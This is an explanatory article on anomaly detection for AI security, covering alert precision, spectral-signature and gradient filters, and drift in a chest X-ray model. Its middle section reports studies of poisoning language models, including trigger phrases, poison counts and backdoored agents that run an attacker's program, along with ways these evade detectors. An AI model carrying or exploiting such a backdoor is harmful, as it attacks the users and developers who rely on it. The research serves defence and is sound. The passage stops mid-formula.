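# Anomaly detection in AI systems: security and governance

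## What an anomaly is and how a detector is judged

Anomaly detection, a branch of statistics and machine learning, is the search for observations that depart from an established pattern. Banks use it to detect stolen cards, manufacturers use it to detect failing machines, and computer security specialists have used it to look for intruders since the 1980s. In an AI system, the observations can be training examples, user inputs, the numbers a neural network computes internally, its outputs, or the actions of an agent, which is a model that carries out tasks over many steps with tools such as a shell or a browser. The people responsible for such systems want to know early if somebody has planted bad training data, a model has begun to fail, or an agent is doing something nobody asked for. They often cannot describe the problem in advance, but they can usually describe, at least roughly, how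 the system normally behaves.

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that "deviates considerably from some concept of normality". Let p⁺(x) be the probability density of normal data at the point x, which measures how concentrated normal observations are there. The anomalies are the points where p⁺(x) ≤ τ, for a cut-off τ low enough that normal data rarely falls below it. Whether an observation is anomalous therefore depends on the baseline, which is the data or behaviour that the user takes as normal, and not on whether the observation is harmful. The same observation may be ordinary against a different baseline.

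Suppose the baseline for a bank's customer-service chatbot is last month's conversations. If nearly all the messages in them run to fewer than 200 words, a 40,000-word message is an anomaly, whatever its cause. It may be an error, such as a logging fault that joined a day's messages together, or an attack that hides an instruction to reveal account data deep inside a long text. It may also be a rare but legitimate event, such as a customer pasting in a whole mortgage contract to ask about one clause. An example of novelty is when the bank launches a savings account and customers begin to ask, and keep asking, questions unlike any in the baseline, which then needs an update. Drift is a change over time in what a system receives or how it behaves. For example, customers may move from one-line questions to long ones over a year without any single day looking odd.

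The field uses these terms more loosely. *Meta-survey on outlier and anomaly detection* (2023), a survey of earlier surveys, found no agreement on how outlier, anomaly and novelty differ, and Ruff and colleagues treat the three as one because the same methods find all of them. The differences still matter to an operator, because the right response is to repair the log in one case, block the user in another and leave the customer alone in a third. Some attacks also produce no anomaly, as when a thief with a stolen password asks the chatbot for an account balance and looks like any other customer.

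### Single points, contexts and sequences

The standard classification comes from *Anomaly Detection* (Chandola, Banerjee and Kumar, 2009). A point anomaly is a single item that stands out from the rest of the data, like the 40,000-word message or a card payment far above anything its owner normally spends. A contextual anomaly is odd only in its setting. In the paper's example, a shopper usually spends $100 a week but $1,000 in Christmas week, so spending $1,000 in a week in July is an anomaly. Similarly, opening the payroll database is routine for a coding agent if its task concerns payroll, but strange if its task is to fix a web page. To catch this, the detector needs information about the task as well as the action, and its builder must decide beforehand what counts as context.

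A collective anomaly is an unusual combination of observations that may each be ordinary. Chandola and colleagues give the example of a computer log that records a buffer overflow (a program writing past the memory reserved for it), then a remote login, then a file transfer. Each event occurs elsewhere in the log without significance, but this sequence matches a typical break-in followed by the copying of data. An agent that reads a file of credentials, compresses a folder and uploads it to an outside address is hard to detect for the same reason. Chandola and colleagues also observed that the interesting anomalies in most applications are of these complex kinds, while most research on algorithms had focused on anomalies in single data points.

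### Two ways to look for an intruder

Anomaly detection in security goes back to Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987). Denning hypothesized that anyone exploiting a system's weaknesses will use the system abnormally. Her model kept a statistical profile of each user's habits, such as login times and the programs they ran, and compared new log records with it. In one of its simplest tests, a count was abnormal if it was more than a chosen number of standard deviations from that user's average.

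Signature detection instead searches for behaviour the defender has already defined as bad, as a virus scanner searches files for known malicious code. Stefan Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) compares the two methods. Signatures catch known attacks quickly, but they need constant updating and have difficulty with new ones. In the largest evaluation of that period, run by Lincoln Laboratory for the US defence research agency DARPA, the detection rates of signature systems fell sharply on unfamiliar attacks. Anomaly detection can in principle notice a new attack, or an employee abusing legitimate access. Its particular weakness is that a patient attacker can gradually train the detector to treat illegitimate activity as normal. Researchers were already proposing to combine the two methods in 1988.

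### Baseline, score, threshold, response

A detector compares each new observation with a baseline and gives it an anomaly score, which is higher the worse the observation fits. When the score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alert, and a person or program must then respond.

The baseline is seldom free of anomalies. Operators usually build it from unlabelled records and assume that nearly all are normal. If undetected attacks are among those records, the detector learns to treat them as normal. Ruff and colleagues note that the boundary around normal data becomes more distorted as the contaminated share grows.

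Plain distance from the average is often a misleading anomaly score because features vary together. Suppose a chatbot's operator records the length of each request and the length of each answer, and rescales both to have mean 0 and variance 1. Long requests tend to get long answers, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) is a long request with a long answer, and (2, −2) is an equally long request with an unusually short answer. Both points are the same ordinary distance from the mean, √8 or about 2.8.

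The Mahalanobis distance, named after the Indian statistician P. C. Mahalanobis, corrects for the correlation:

D² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here x is the observation, μ the mean of the baseline, and Σ the covariance matrix, a table of how much each feature varies and how much each pair varies together. For two features a and b with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ, the formula reduces to

D² = (a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²)

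At (2, 2) the numerator is 4 − 7.2 + 4 = 0.8 and the denominator is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so D² is about 4.2 and D is about 2.1. At (2, −2) the middle term changes sign, so the numerator becomes 15.2, D² is 80 and D is about 8.9. The second point's distance is more than four times as large because the point doesn't fit the correlation between the features, even though neither coordinate is unusual on its own.

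Other scores use different definitions of normality. A density score rises as the estimated frequency of similar observations in the baseline falls. A reconstruction score is the error a model makes when it compresses and rebuilds an observation, having learned to do so on normal data. Other methods include the isolation forest, which scores a point by how few random cuts separate it from the rest. No score can make up for badly chosen features. Ruff and colleagues point out that, pixel by pixel, a white cat can resemble a white dog more than it resembles other cats.

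The detector flags any exchange that scores above a threshold. If the two chatbot features follow a bell-shaped distribution, the share of normal points with a Mahalanobis distance above D is e^(−D²/2). About 12% of normal exchanges then score at least as high as (2, 2). A threshold of 3 flags 1.1% of normal exchanges, and a threshold of about 4.8 flags only one in 100,000. Real data seldom follows the bell curve that far from the mean, so operators more often set the threshold from the scores of past normal data. A threshold at the 99th percentile of those scores flags about 1% of normal exchanges. Very strict thresholds are hard to set this way because 10,000 normal examples, for instance, are too few to show what score only one in 100,000 would exceed.

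Acting on every alert is expensive, and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. As a compromise, *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes waiting-time policies, which set in advance how the defender responds to signals.

### Why most alerts are false

A few numbers describe how well a detector works. The detection rate is the share of targets it flags. The false positive rate is the share of normal observations it flags. Precision is the share of alerts that are true, and it is the most important measure for the person reading them. In security the target is usually an attack, so an alert about something unusual but harmless counts as false.

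Suppose an AI service handles one million sessions a day, ten of them malicious, and its detector catches 99% of malicious sessions with a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 9.9 of the ten, on average. It also flags 1% of the other 999,990, which is about 10,000. An analyst who opens an alert at random has roughly one chance in a thousand of finding an attack. With π for the share of sessions that are malicious, d for the detection rate and f for the false positive rate, Bayes' theorem gives

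precision = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

For half the alerts to be true, the number of false alerts must equal the number of true ones, so the false positive rate f must be 9.9 / 999,990, or about one in 100,000. This is one-thousandth of the detector's original 1% rate.

| False positive rate | False alerts a day | True alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 9.9 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9.9 | 1% |
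| 0.01% | 100 | 9.9 | 9% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9.9 | 50% |

The table overstates performance at higher thresholds because it holds the detection rate at 99% throughout. In practice, a detector with a higher threshold also misses more attacks. But even perfect detection would hardly help, since it would add only one true alert every ten days.

Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in terms of the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to ignore how rare something is when judging a test for it. He imagined a small site with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each touching ten records. With a false positive rate of one in 100,000, precision was 66% even if the detector caught every intrusion, and 58% at a more realistic detection rate of 70%. With a false positive rate of one in 1,000, precision fell to about 2%, and he expected that nobody would still care when the alarm went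 off. He had no experiments on security staff, but studies of operators in power stations and paper mills suggested to him that people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

The same arithmetic applies to any rare target, including in preparing training data. *How Should We Model the Probability of a Language?* (2026) revisits an example in which a program searches 100 billion web documents for 10,000 in a rare language. The program finds 9,900 of them, but with a false positive rate of 0.01% it also collects ten million documents in other languages, so about one in a thousand of the documents it collects is in the right language. This precision matches that of the session detector above because the target is a hundred times rarer and the false positive rate is a hundred times lower.

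Published evaluations often report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The AUROC equals the probability that a random anomaly scores above a random normal case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing detectors without first choosing a threshold, but it doesn't account for how rare anomalies are. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) restates this limitation for summaries of this kind.

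*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) shows that a detector with a respectable AUROC can still produce mostly false alerts. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879. When 2% of cases were attacks and the threshold was set to catch 80% of them, it produced 12.2 false alerts for every true one. When 0.1% of cases were attacks, its precision was 0.4%. A recurrent neural network ranked cases better, with an AUROC of 0.936, and its precision was about 24% at the 2% rate, but it caught only 68% of attacks when its threshold was meant to catch 80%. The choice of harmless cases mattered about as much as the rarity of attacks. At the 2% rate, the first detector's precision was 11.7% against plainly benign cases and 3.9% against cases that are easy to mistake for attacks. A precision figure should therefore be reported with the attack rate and the kind of normal behaviour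 the detector had to distinguish from attacks.

Language models used as checkers also have low precision when anomalies are rare. *HALLMARK* (2026) examined tools that look for invented citations in papers. If 2% of citations are invented, the best independent checker, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reaches a precision of about 16%. Precision at a given base rate depends only on the ratio of the detection rate to the false positive rate, and at 2% that ratio must be 49 for half the flags to be right. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) assumed a more favourable base rate of 8% in its test of monitors that try to predict unethical behaviour from an unfinished record. None of the models it tested had both few misses and enough precision for reliable use.

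### Unusual does not mean malicious

Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised a deeper objection in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They observed that despite a large research literature on machine learning for intrusion detection, very few such systems were in real operation, and signature matching dominated in practice. They argued that machine learning is best at recognising things that resemble its examples. A spam filter learns from both spam and ordinary mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal examples and has to treat anything else as suspect. This is safe only if the examples cover everything normal. Network traffic is too varied for that, and harmless new activity appears in it all the time.

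By Axelsson's arithmetic, a better detector could solve the problem. But Sommer and Paxson argue that many false alerts are accurate reports of something unusual, so better detection of the unusual will not remove them. Suppose that 1,000 of the million daily sessions are harmless but unusual. A detector that flags every unusual session and no ordinary one would still have a precision of about 1%, even if all ten malicious sessions were unusual too.

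Another reason they gave is that mistakes do more harm than in most uses of machine learning. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, while a false alert uses up an analyst's time and a missed intrusion can be ruinous. They also described a "semantic gap" between the detector's report that a session is abnormal and the analyst's need to know what happened and whether it matters. Finally, realistic public data for testing was scarce. Some of these problems remain. *A First-Principles Evaluation of Graph-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) studied five recent systems and listed nine gaps in how the field evaluates them, including how much the threshold varies and how long an alert takes to arrive after the event.

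A defender of the method can answer that an alert need not be treated as an accusation. If an anomaly is only something that warrants examination, the detector only has to rank cases in a useful order, and a team that can examine fifty cases a day may reasonably start with the fifty highest scores. This is a fair reply where examining a case takes little effort, but it does little for an operator whose system blocks users automatically.

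The defender can also narrow the baseline, as recommended by Sommer and Paxson, who still saw some use for machine learning in detection. A single program that does one job has far fewer harmless ways to behave unusually than a whole network does. Axelsson's comparison offers some support for this approach. He judged that anomaly-based methods were far from the false positive rate he required, but one of the results that came close was from a model trained on the usual order of system calls (requests to the operating system) in individual programs.

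Another answer is to count something larger than a session, such as an account. Suppose the million sessions come from 100,000 accounts with ten sessions each, and one attacker is behind all ten malicious ones. If the detector wrongly flags each harmless session with a probability of 1%, independently of the others, and the operator looks only at accounts with four or more flags, false alerts fall from 10,000 a day to about one every five days. The attacker's account is still almost certain to appear. But false flags are often not independent. A customer with odd but innocent habits will be odd in every session, and will collect ten flags as easily as the attacker does. Grouping therefore removes only the false alerts that come from chance, and Sommer and Paxson's objection still applies to the rest.

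The semantic gap may have changed most since 2010, because a language model can now do part of the explaining. *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026) describes a system that investigates security incidents and looks for malicious activity that existing alerts missed. When it finds some, it drafts an alert with a description, a severity and the supporting evidence. It suppresses drafts that lack evidence or repeat what analysts already have. Analysts therefore get an account of events they can check, which is more useful than a score alone. The system still depends on telemetry, the logs and measurements that computers emit about their own activity, so it cannot find an attack that leaves no trace there.

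The last answer is that a defender who gives up on anomaly detection is left with signatures, which have a poor record on attacks that nobody has described yet. Despite his doubts about false alarms, Axelsson left open whether anyone could catch new intrusions, or intruders posing as legitimate users, without anomaly detection.

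## Finding poisoned examples in training data

Data poisoning means planting examples in training data to change what a model learns. It can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger, such as a mark in a picture or an odd phrase. Ordinary testing seldom exposes a backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger. A developer can instead search for the poisoned examples by comparing each example with the rest of the data. This works only if most examples are clean and the poisoned ones differ measurably from them.

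### Spectral signatures in images

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) described a detection method that researchers still use to test new attacks. The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. In one attack, the training set also contained pictures of planes that had a small mark added and were labelled "bird". A network trained on this set classifies ordinary planes correctly but labels marked planes as birds.

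The signal was too weak to find in the raw pixels. It is much stronger in the network's representation of an image, which is the list of numbers that one of its later layers computes. The mark alone is enough to predict the label, so training gives it a lot of weight. The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the whole data set, poison included.
2. For each label, collect the representation R(x) of every image x with that label, and subtract the label's mean representation m from each.
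3. Stack the results as the rows of a matrix and find its top right singular vector v. This is the direction, of length 1, in which the images with that label vary most.
4. Give each image the anomaly score ((R(x) − m) · v)², its squared projection onto that direction.
5. Remove the images with the highest scores, one and a half times as many as the largest number of poisoned images the defender expects.
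6. Train a new network from scratch on the rest.

Suppose a label has ten images, two of them poisoned, and a representation consists of only two numbers. The mean is (12, 20).

| Images | Representation | After subtracting the mean | Distance from the mean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six clean | (10, 18), (10, 19), (10, 19), (10, 21), (10, 21), (10, 22) | (−2, −2) to (−2, 2) | 2.2 to 2.8 | 4 |
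| Two clean but unusual | (10, 12), (10, 28) | (−2, −8), (−2, 8) | 8.2 | 4 |
| Two poisoned | (20, 20), (20, 20) | (8, 0), (8, 0) | 8.0 | 64 |

After the subtraction, the squares of the first number add up to 8 × 4 + 2 × 64 = 160, and those of the second add up to 140. The two numbers are uncorrelated and the first has the larger sum, so v points along the first, (1, 0). The poisoned images then score 8² = 64, and all the clean ones score (−2)² = 4. Ranking by distance from the mean would have put the two unusual clean images first. If the defender expects at most two poisoned images, the method removes three images, including one clean one.

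On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues reported sixteen main runs with 250 or 500 poisoned images, equal to 5% or 10% of the target label's images. The first network in each run classified about 92–93% of ordinary test images correctly, but it gave marked images the attacker's label between 74% and nearly 100% of the time. The removal step took out every poisoned image in nine runs. In the worst run it left 57 of 250, but the backdoor's success rate still fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, compared with 1.2% for a network trained without poisoned images. In the other runs, the success rate after retraining was also within one percentage point of a clean network's.

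The method tolerates many false positives. A defender who expects up to 250 poisoned images but doesn't know the target label removes 375 images from each of the ten labels, or 3,750 in all. At least 3,500 of these are clean, so precision is under 7%. However, no analyst has to examine the removed images, and the defender loses 7% of the clean training set.

### A backdoor from 250 documents

Language models learn from very large, messy collections of text, much of it from the public web, where anyone can publish. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a backdoor in such models. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which for a large model would mean an implausible number of documents.

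The team trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model received about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter, so the largest learned from 260 billion tokens, over 20 times as many as the smallest. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data. They also varied the amount of clean data for the two smaller sizes and trained each configuration three times, for 72 models.

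The attack planted a simple behaviour in the model, which was to write gibberish after a trigger phrase and behave normally otherwise. The researchers measured its success by the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is higher the less predictable a text is to a language model, and a rise of 50 meant visibly degraded text. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack did not work reliably on any model with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest's.

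The same pattern held for two other behaviours, a switch from English to German and compliance with harmful requests, the latter planted during fine-tuning (the later training that adapts a finished model to a task). In the fine-tuning tests on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

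Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the pretraining backdoors survive the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Their largest model was small by commercial standards, and they note that more complex behaviours might need more poison. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. In its account of the study, Anthropic adds that attackers' main difficulty has always been getting documents into a training set at all. It calls poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the defender can inspect the data after the attacker has chosen the poison.

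A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor survives later training on clean data, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models on a corpus of 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of it poisoned, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run shell commands. The planted behaviour was a command that downloads and runs an attacker's program. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% at 1.7 billion parameters and 13.1% at 0.6 billion. Poisoned and clean models did about equally well on tests of ordinary ability.

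That much poison amounts to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. In a single training run with 2,500 poisoned documents and a rarer trigger, the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of prompts. A small, fixed number of poisoned documents may therefore be enough only for simple behaviours.

Whether poisoning survives fine-tuning also depends on what the attacker plants. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) planted a preference for one company over its rival. Poisoning 0.1% of tokens raised the preference by 19 percentage points in their 1.3-billion-parameter model, but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Larger models retained less of the effect than smaller ones, the opposite of the trend Hu and colleagues found.

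### Why the image method does not carry over

Spectral signature detection depends on labels. The few thousand similar pictures labeled "bird" form a narrow baseline, and a poisoned picture stands out partly because its label is wrong. Pretraining text has no labels, and the model learns to predict the next token in everything from recipes to court rulings and computer code, so a defender has no class mean to subtract. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies the method to code models, but still computes the scores separately for each label.

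Even with labels, the method fails if the poisoned examples don't stand out from the rest of their class. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested it on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned. The defender knew which class to search. The method flagged 135 images in each set, but for most pairs of classes, none of those images was poisoned.

The poisoned share must also be large enough to influence v. Suppose the label in the worked example has 8,000 clean images in the same pattern as the original eight, but still only two poisoned ones. The squares of the first number now add up to about 200, and those of the second to 140,000. As a result, v points along the second number, on which the poisoned images are exactly average. They score 0, and the highest scores, 64, all belong to clean images.

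Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the method is sure to work. Let ε be the poisoned share, and let σ² be an upper limit on the variance of both the clean and the poisoned representations in any direction. The distance between the mean of the clean examples and the mean of the poisoned ones must satisfy

distance² ≥ 6σ² / ε

At ε = 5%, the means must be about 11σ apart to meet the condition. For 250 documents in a corpus of 100 million, ε is 0.00025% and the distance rises to about 1,550σ. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed at smaller distances, though detection gets harder as the poisoned share shrinks. The defender also has to train the network twice, which takes little compute for small photographs but a great deal for a large language model.

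Any other filter for such a corpus runs into the base-rate problem. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, it flags 100,000 clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones, so at best about one flagged document in 400 is poisoned. Deleting 100,000 documents out of 100 million does little harm, provided they are not concentrated in, say, one rare language. But a developer who wants to know whether an attack took place, and who was behind it, has to read them.

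If the developer deletes flagged examples, the detection rate matters more than precision. In the 250-document study, 100 documents were too few to plant the backdoor reliably, so a filter that removed 150 of the 250 would probably have stopped it. An attacker can plant more, but a filter that removes 90% of poison, whatever the amount, forces the attacker to plant ten times as much. Hu and colleagues, however, argue that filters need near-perfect detection because so little poison is enough for an attack to succeed. Developers cannot easily estimate the detection rate for a kind of poison nobody has seen before.

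### Detectors for text

Developers already use quality filters to discard most of the text they collect from the web. Graf and colleagues tested whether such filters would also stop text that an attacker posts in the comment sections of other people's websites. They planted the text in stored copies of pages, not on the live web. They found comments on 3.4% of pages, and on 71.9% of those, the planted comment survived conversion to plain text. Filters for length, repetition, language and quality then let through 5.5% of the remaining pages. The product of these rates is about 0.13%, so an attacker would have to reach roughly 190,000 pages for 250 to end up in the training data.

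That is a real obstacle, but it has little to do with recognising poison. The same filters let through only 7.2% of pages with their natural comments, not much more than the share of poisoned pages. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their training documents. Rewriting removed the signal from poison meant to produce gibberish, the behaviour in the 250-document study, but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims meant to change a model's beliefs.

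Perplexity is an obvious anomaly score for text because planted text might read strangely. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tested perplexity on poisoned fine-tuning data for three benchmarks, at a false positive rate of at most 5%.

| Benchmark | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | Poison caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.7 | 20.7 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
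| TweetEval Sentiment (tweets) | 233.1 | 59.0 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject (harmless requests that models tend to refuse) | 92.4 | 34.8 | 0.084 | 0% |

An AUROC below 0.5 means the poisoned examples usually looked more normal than the clean ones. Real tweets are full of slang and misspellings, which made them less predictable than the poisoned text. A filter that removed the most predictable text would have done much better on tweets and refusals, but the defender would have to know beforehand which kind of oddity to look for.

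Detectors designed specifically to find unusual text did no better when *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three of them, along with a language model acting as judge, on fine-tuning data from outside contributors. Most configurations caught no poisoned examples, because the poison resembled ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

A better result comes from Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, whose filter looks at the effect of an example on the model instead of at its wording. For each example it computes the gradient, a matrix of the changes that training on this example would make to the model's output layer. It then measures how evenly the gradient spreads over different directions. If p₁ to p₁₆ are the sixteen largest singular values of the matrix, rescaled to add up to 1, the score is

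H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

The score is near 0 if one direction dominates and 1 if all sixteen are equal. Clean examples mostly reinforce what the model already does, so their gradients are concentrated and their scores are low. Poisoned examples train the model on both the task and the hidden behaviour, so their gradients are more spread out and their scores are higher. The filter sets its threshold at the dip between the two groups of scores. It works without labels and without comparing examples with one another.

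Zhao and colleagues report that the filter caught every poisoned example in all sixteen combinations of four question-answering data sets and four attacks, and that no backdoor worked afterwards. On WebQA, one of the data sets, its precision works out at 54–58%, so it flagged roughly 9% of the clean examples. An older clustering method, GraCeFul, flagged almost no clean examples on WebQA but missed about 11% of the poisoned ones. The backdoors still failed, which again suggests that a filter can prevent a backdoor without catching every poisoned example.

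These tests differ greatly from pretraining. Poison made up 10% of the test data by default and never less than 1%, which is 4,000 times the share that 250 poisoned documents would make up in a set of 100 million. So few poisoned documents would be unlikely to produce a visible second group of scores, and the filter would have to use a fixed threshold instead. If it still flagged 9% of the clean documents, the developer would lose nine million of them. Speed is less of a problem. At 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, one processor would take 23 to 58 days to check 100 million documents. Web pages are longer than quiz questions, so they would take more time, but the work is easy to divide among many machines.

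Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report the most discouraging result so far in *Phantom Transfer*. They used fine-tuning data to give models a hidden liking for a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom, and tested eleven defences on the data. These included spectral signatures and an isolation forest, both applied to numerical summaries of the text, as well as a language model given a full description of the attack and a method that had a model paraphrase every answer. None reliably removed the effect. Every example in the data was poisoned by default, so methods that look for a deviant minority had no clean majority to compare it with. The language model that had the attack description also failed, even though it did not need a clean majority for comparison.

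Draganov and colleagues also found that this attack's strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples. Poisoning 2,000 of 5,000 examples had about the same effect as poisoning 4,000 of 10,000. The finding that only the absolute number matters therefore does not hold for every kind of poison.

*TraceGuard* (2026) explains why results vary so much. Once defenders treat some feature as evidence of poisoning, an attacker can design poison that lacks it. The paper therefore proposes looking for properties that an attacker cannot suppress without weakening the attack. It also notes that defenders do not know how much of the data is poisoned, so they must work out what share to remove for each corpus. With spectral signatures, they have to guess this share. A survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), finds defences largely ineffective against poison that looks statistically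 benign. If the training data is no longer available, defenders can only examine the finished model, as *ToxScreen* (2026) does.

### Provenance, checksums and access control

A developer who cannot recognise poison by its content can still check where a document came from and whether anyone has changed it. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on such checks, *AI Data Security* (2025), which it wrote with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is intended for defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, according to CISA's release notice, *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025).

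A provenance record shows where each piece of data came from and what has happened to it since. The guidance recommends keeping it in a cryptographically signed ledger where people can add entries but not alter old ones. If the developer later finds poisoned data, they can trace its source and look for other data from the same place.

Checksums and cryptographic hashes show whether a file has changed. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing a single character produces a different code. Hashes are useful for large data sets that are only lists of web addresses, because a domain on the list may expire and whoever buys it can replace its contents. According to the guidance, enough control to poison such a data set often costs about $1,000, and in one case as little as $60. If the list's compilers publish a hash of each item, anyone who downloads the items later can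 recompute the hashes and discard whatever doesn't match.

A hash check uses the narrowest possible baseline for anomaly detection, a single exact file. It detects any later change, including a harmless spelling correction, but it cannot show that the file was already poisoned when somebody first recorded it.

Access controls limit who can change stored data, and digital signatures show who made each change. Before a training run, the developer should verify the database's certificate. Under the guidance, if the check fails, the developer should abort the training and audit the whole database. Few of the detectors for text come with such clear instructions for responding to an alert.

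The guidance also recommends anomaly detection before training, to find and remove suspicious data points. Given the 2026 experiments, it overstates how well such algorithms can isolate poisoned inputs. It also suggests adding clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" it. Souly and colleagues, writing five months later, found that simple backdoors worked equally well in models trained on over 20 times as much clean data. Dilution may still help against attacks that depend on the percentage of poisoned data, like the one in *Phantom Transfer*.

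Pages gathered from the open web are the hardest case, because they have no trusted curator and no original version to hash, and legitimate pages change all the time. The guidance suggests trusting a piece of content only if it appears on many different websites, and advises organisations that cannot check web-crawled data to avoid it for now. Looking for the same content on many sites offers less protection against malicious comments, because an attacker can post the same claim on all of them. A provenance record has a similar gap, because it may correctly list a respected newspaper as the source of a page even though a stranger wrote the comments.

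Graf and colleagues therefore propose recording provenance in finer detail. A developer could remove comments or filter them separately from the main text, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, and compare successive copies of a page to flag newly added comments. Hu and colleagues also want better control over sources. But since nobody can guarantee clean data, they consider it more practical to check an agent's commands before they run. The backdoor they studied can do harm only by issuing a command, regardless of what the poisoned examples looked like.

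## A chest X-ray model that meets unfamiliar images

A model trained on clean data can still fail after deployment if its inputs change. Hospitals buy new scanners, their patients get older, and new diseases appear. An out-of-distribution input is a kind of input that the training data did not cover, such as a child's X-ray sent to a model trained only on X-rays of adults. A hospital can check images for this one at a time, or it can compare a batch of recent images with an older batch to detect drift.

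*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes data drift, a change in the inputs, from concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers. If a hospital begins to X-ray more elderly patients, its data drifts. If its radiologists adopt a stricter definition of pneumonia, concept drift occurs, because some images that used to count as pneumonia no longer do. A detector that examines only images cannot find this kind of concept drift, because the images have not changed.

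### COVID-19 in Mississauga

COVID-19's arrival in March 2020 provided a natural test. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays of 78,542 adults, taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. They fine-tuned an existing neural network on 10,000 of the hospitals' images to predict 14 findings, such as pneumonia and an enlarged heart. A language program extracted the correct answers from radiologists' reports.

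Because of the pandemic, hazy patches in both lungs, which had been uncommon, suddenly became frequent in the images, and fewer patients came in with other illnesses. Radiologists could easily see both changes, but the model's AUROC, averaged over the findings, stayed almost the same.

The team also tried three detectors that need no correct answers. The first used an autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to turn each X-ray into 512 numbers, and compared those numbers between an earlier and a later period. The second compared the model's 14 predictions. The third combined the two and detected the start and end of the first wave, though with a delay. In later tests with artificial changes to the patient mix, the predictions alone worked nearly as well as the combination.

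The AUROC stayed flat for several reasons. It depends only on ranking, so it need not change when a finding becomes more common. None of the 14 labels was COVID-19, so the model could still do its old tasks well without being able to label the new disease. Averaging also hides changes in individual findings. When Kore and colleagues altered the mix of patients from two hospital sites, the average measures changed by less than 3%, while scores for single findings varied more. However, those single scores were noisy, and tracking all of them is hard work.

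The AUROC could therefore stay flat even though the patients had changed. The drift alarm correctly detected that change but gave no evidence that the model's predictions had become worse.

Accuracy figures are also limited because somebody must supply the correct answers, which may arrive weeks later or cover only a small sample. In an example adapted from Kore and colleagues, 8% of a model's alerts are false for men and 20% for women. Each month the hospital checks alerts for 90 men and 10 women, which was once its patient mix, and finds that 9.2% are false. If the mix reverses, the true figure rises to 18.8%, but the monthly check still gives 9.2%.

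### Comparing two batches

A two-sample test estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the observed one if both batches came from the same distribution. The simplest version compares averages, which can miss differences in spread. Suppose a hospital measures only brightness, and the old batch has the values 4 and 6 while the new one has 2 and 8. Both average 5, although the new images vary more. The test can detect this difference if it also compares the averages of the squared values, which are 26 for the old batch and 34 for the new one.

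The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Kore and colleagues used in all three detectors, applies this idea to a very large number of derived measurements. If φ(x) is the list of measurements for image x, then

MMD² = ‖mean of φ(x) over the old batch − mean of φ(y) over the new batch‖²

In the brightness example this is 0² + 8² = 64. With many measurements it is easier to use a kernel k, a function that gives the similarity of two images and equals the product φ(x) · φ(y). The same quantity is then

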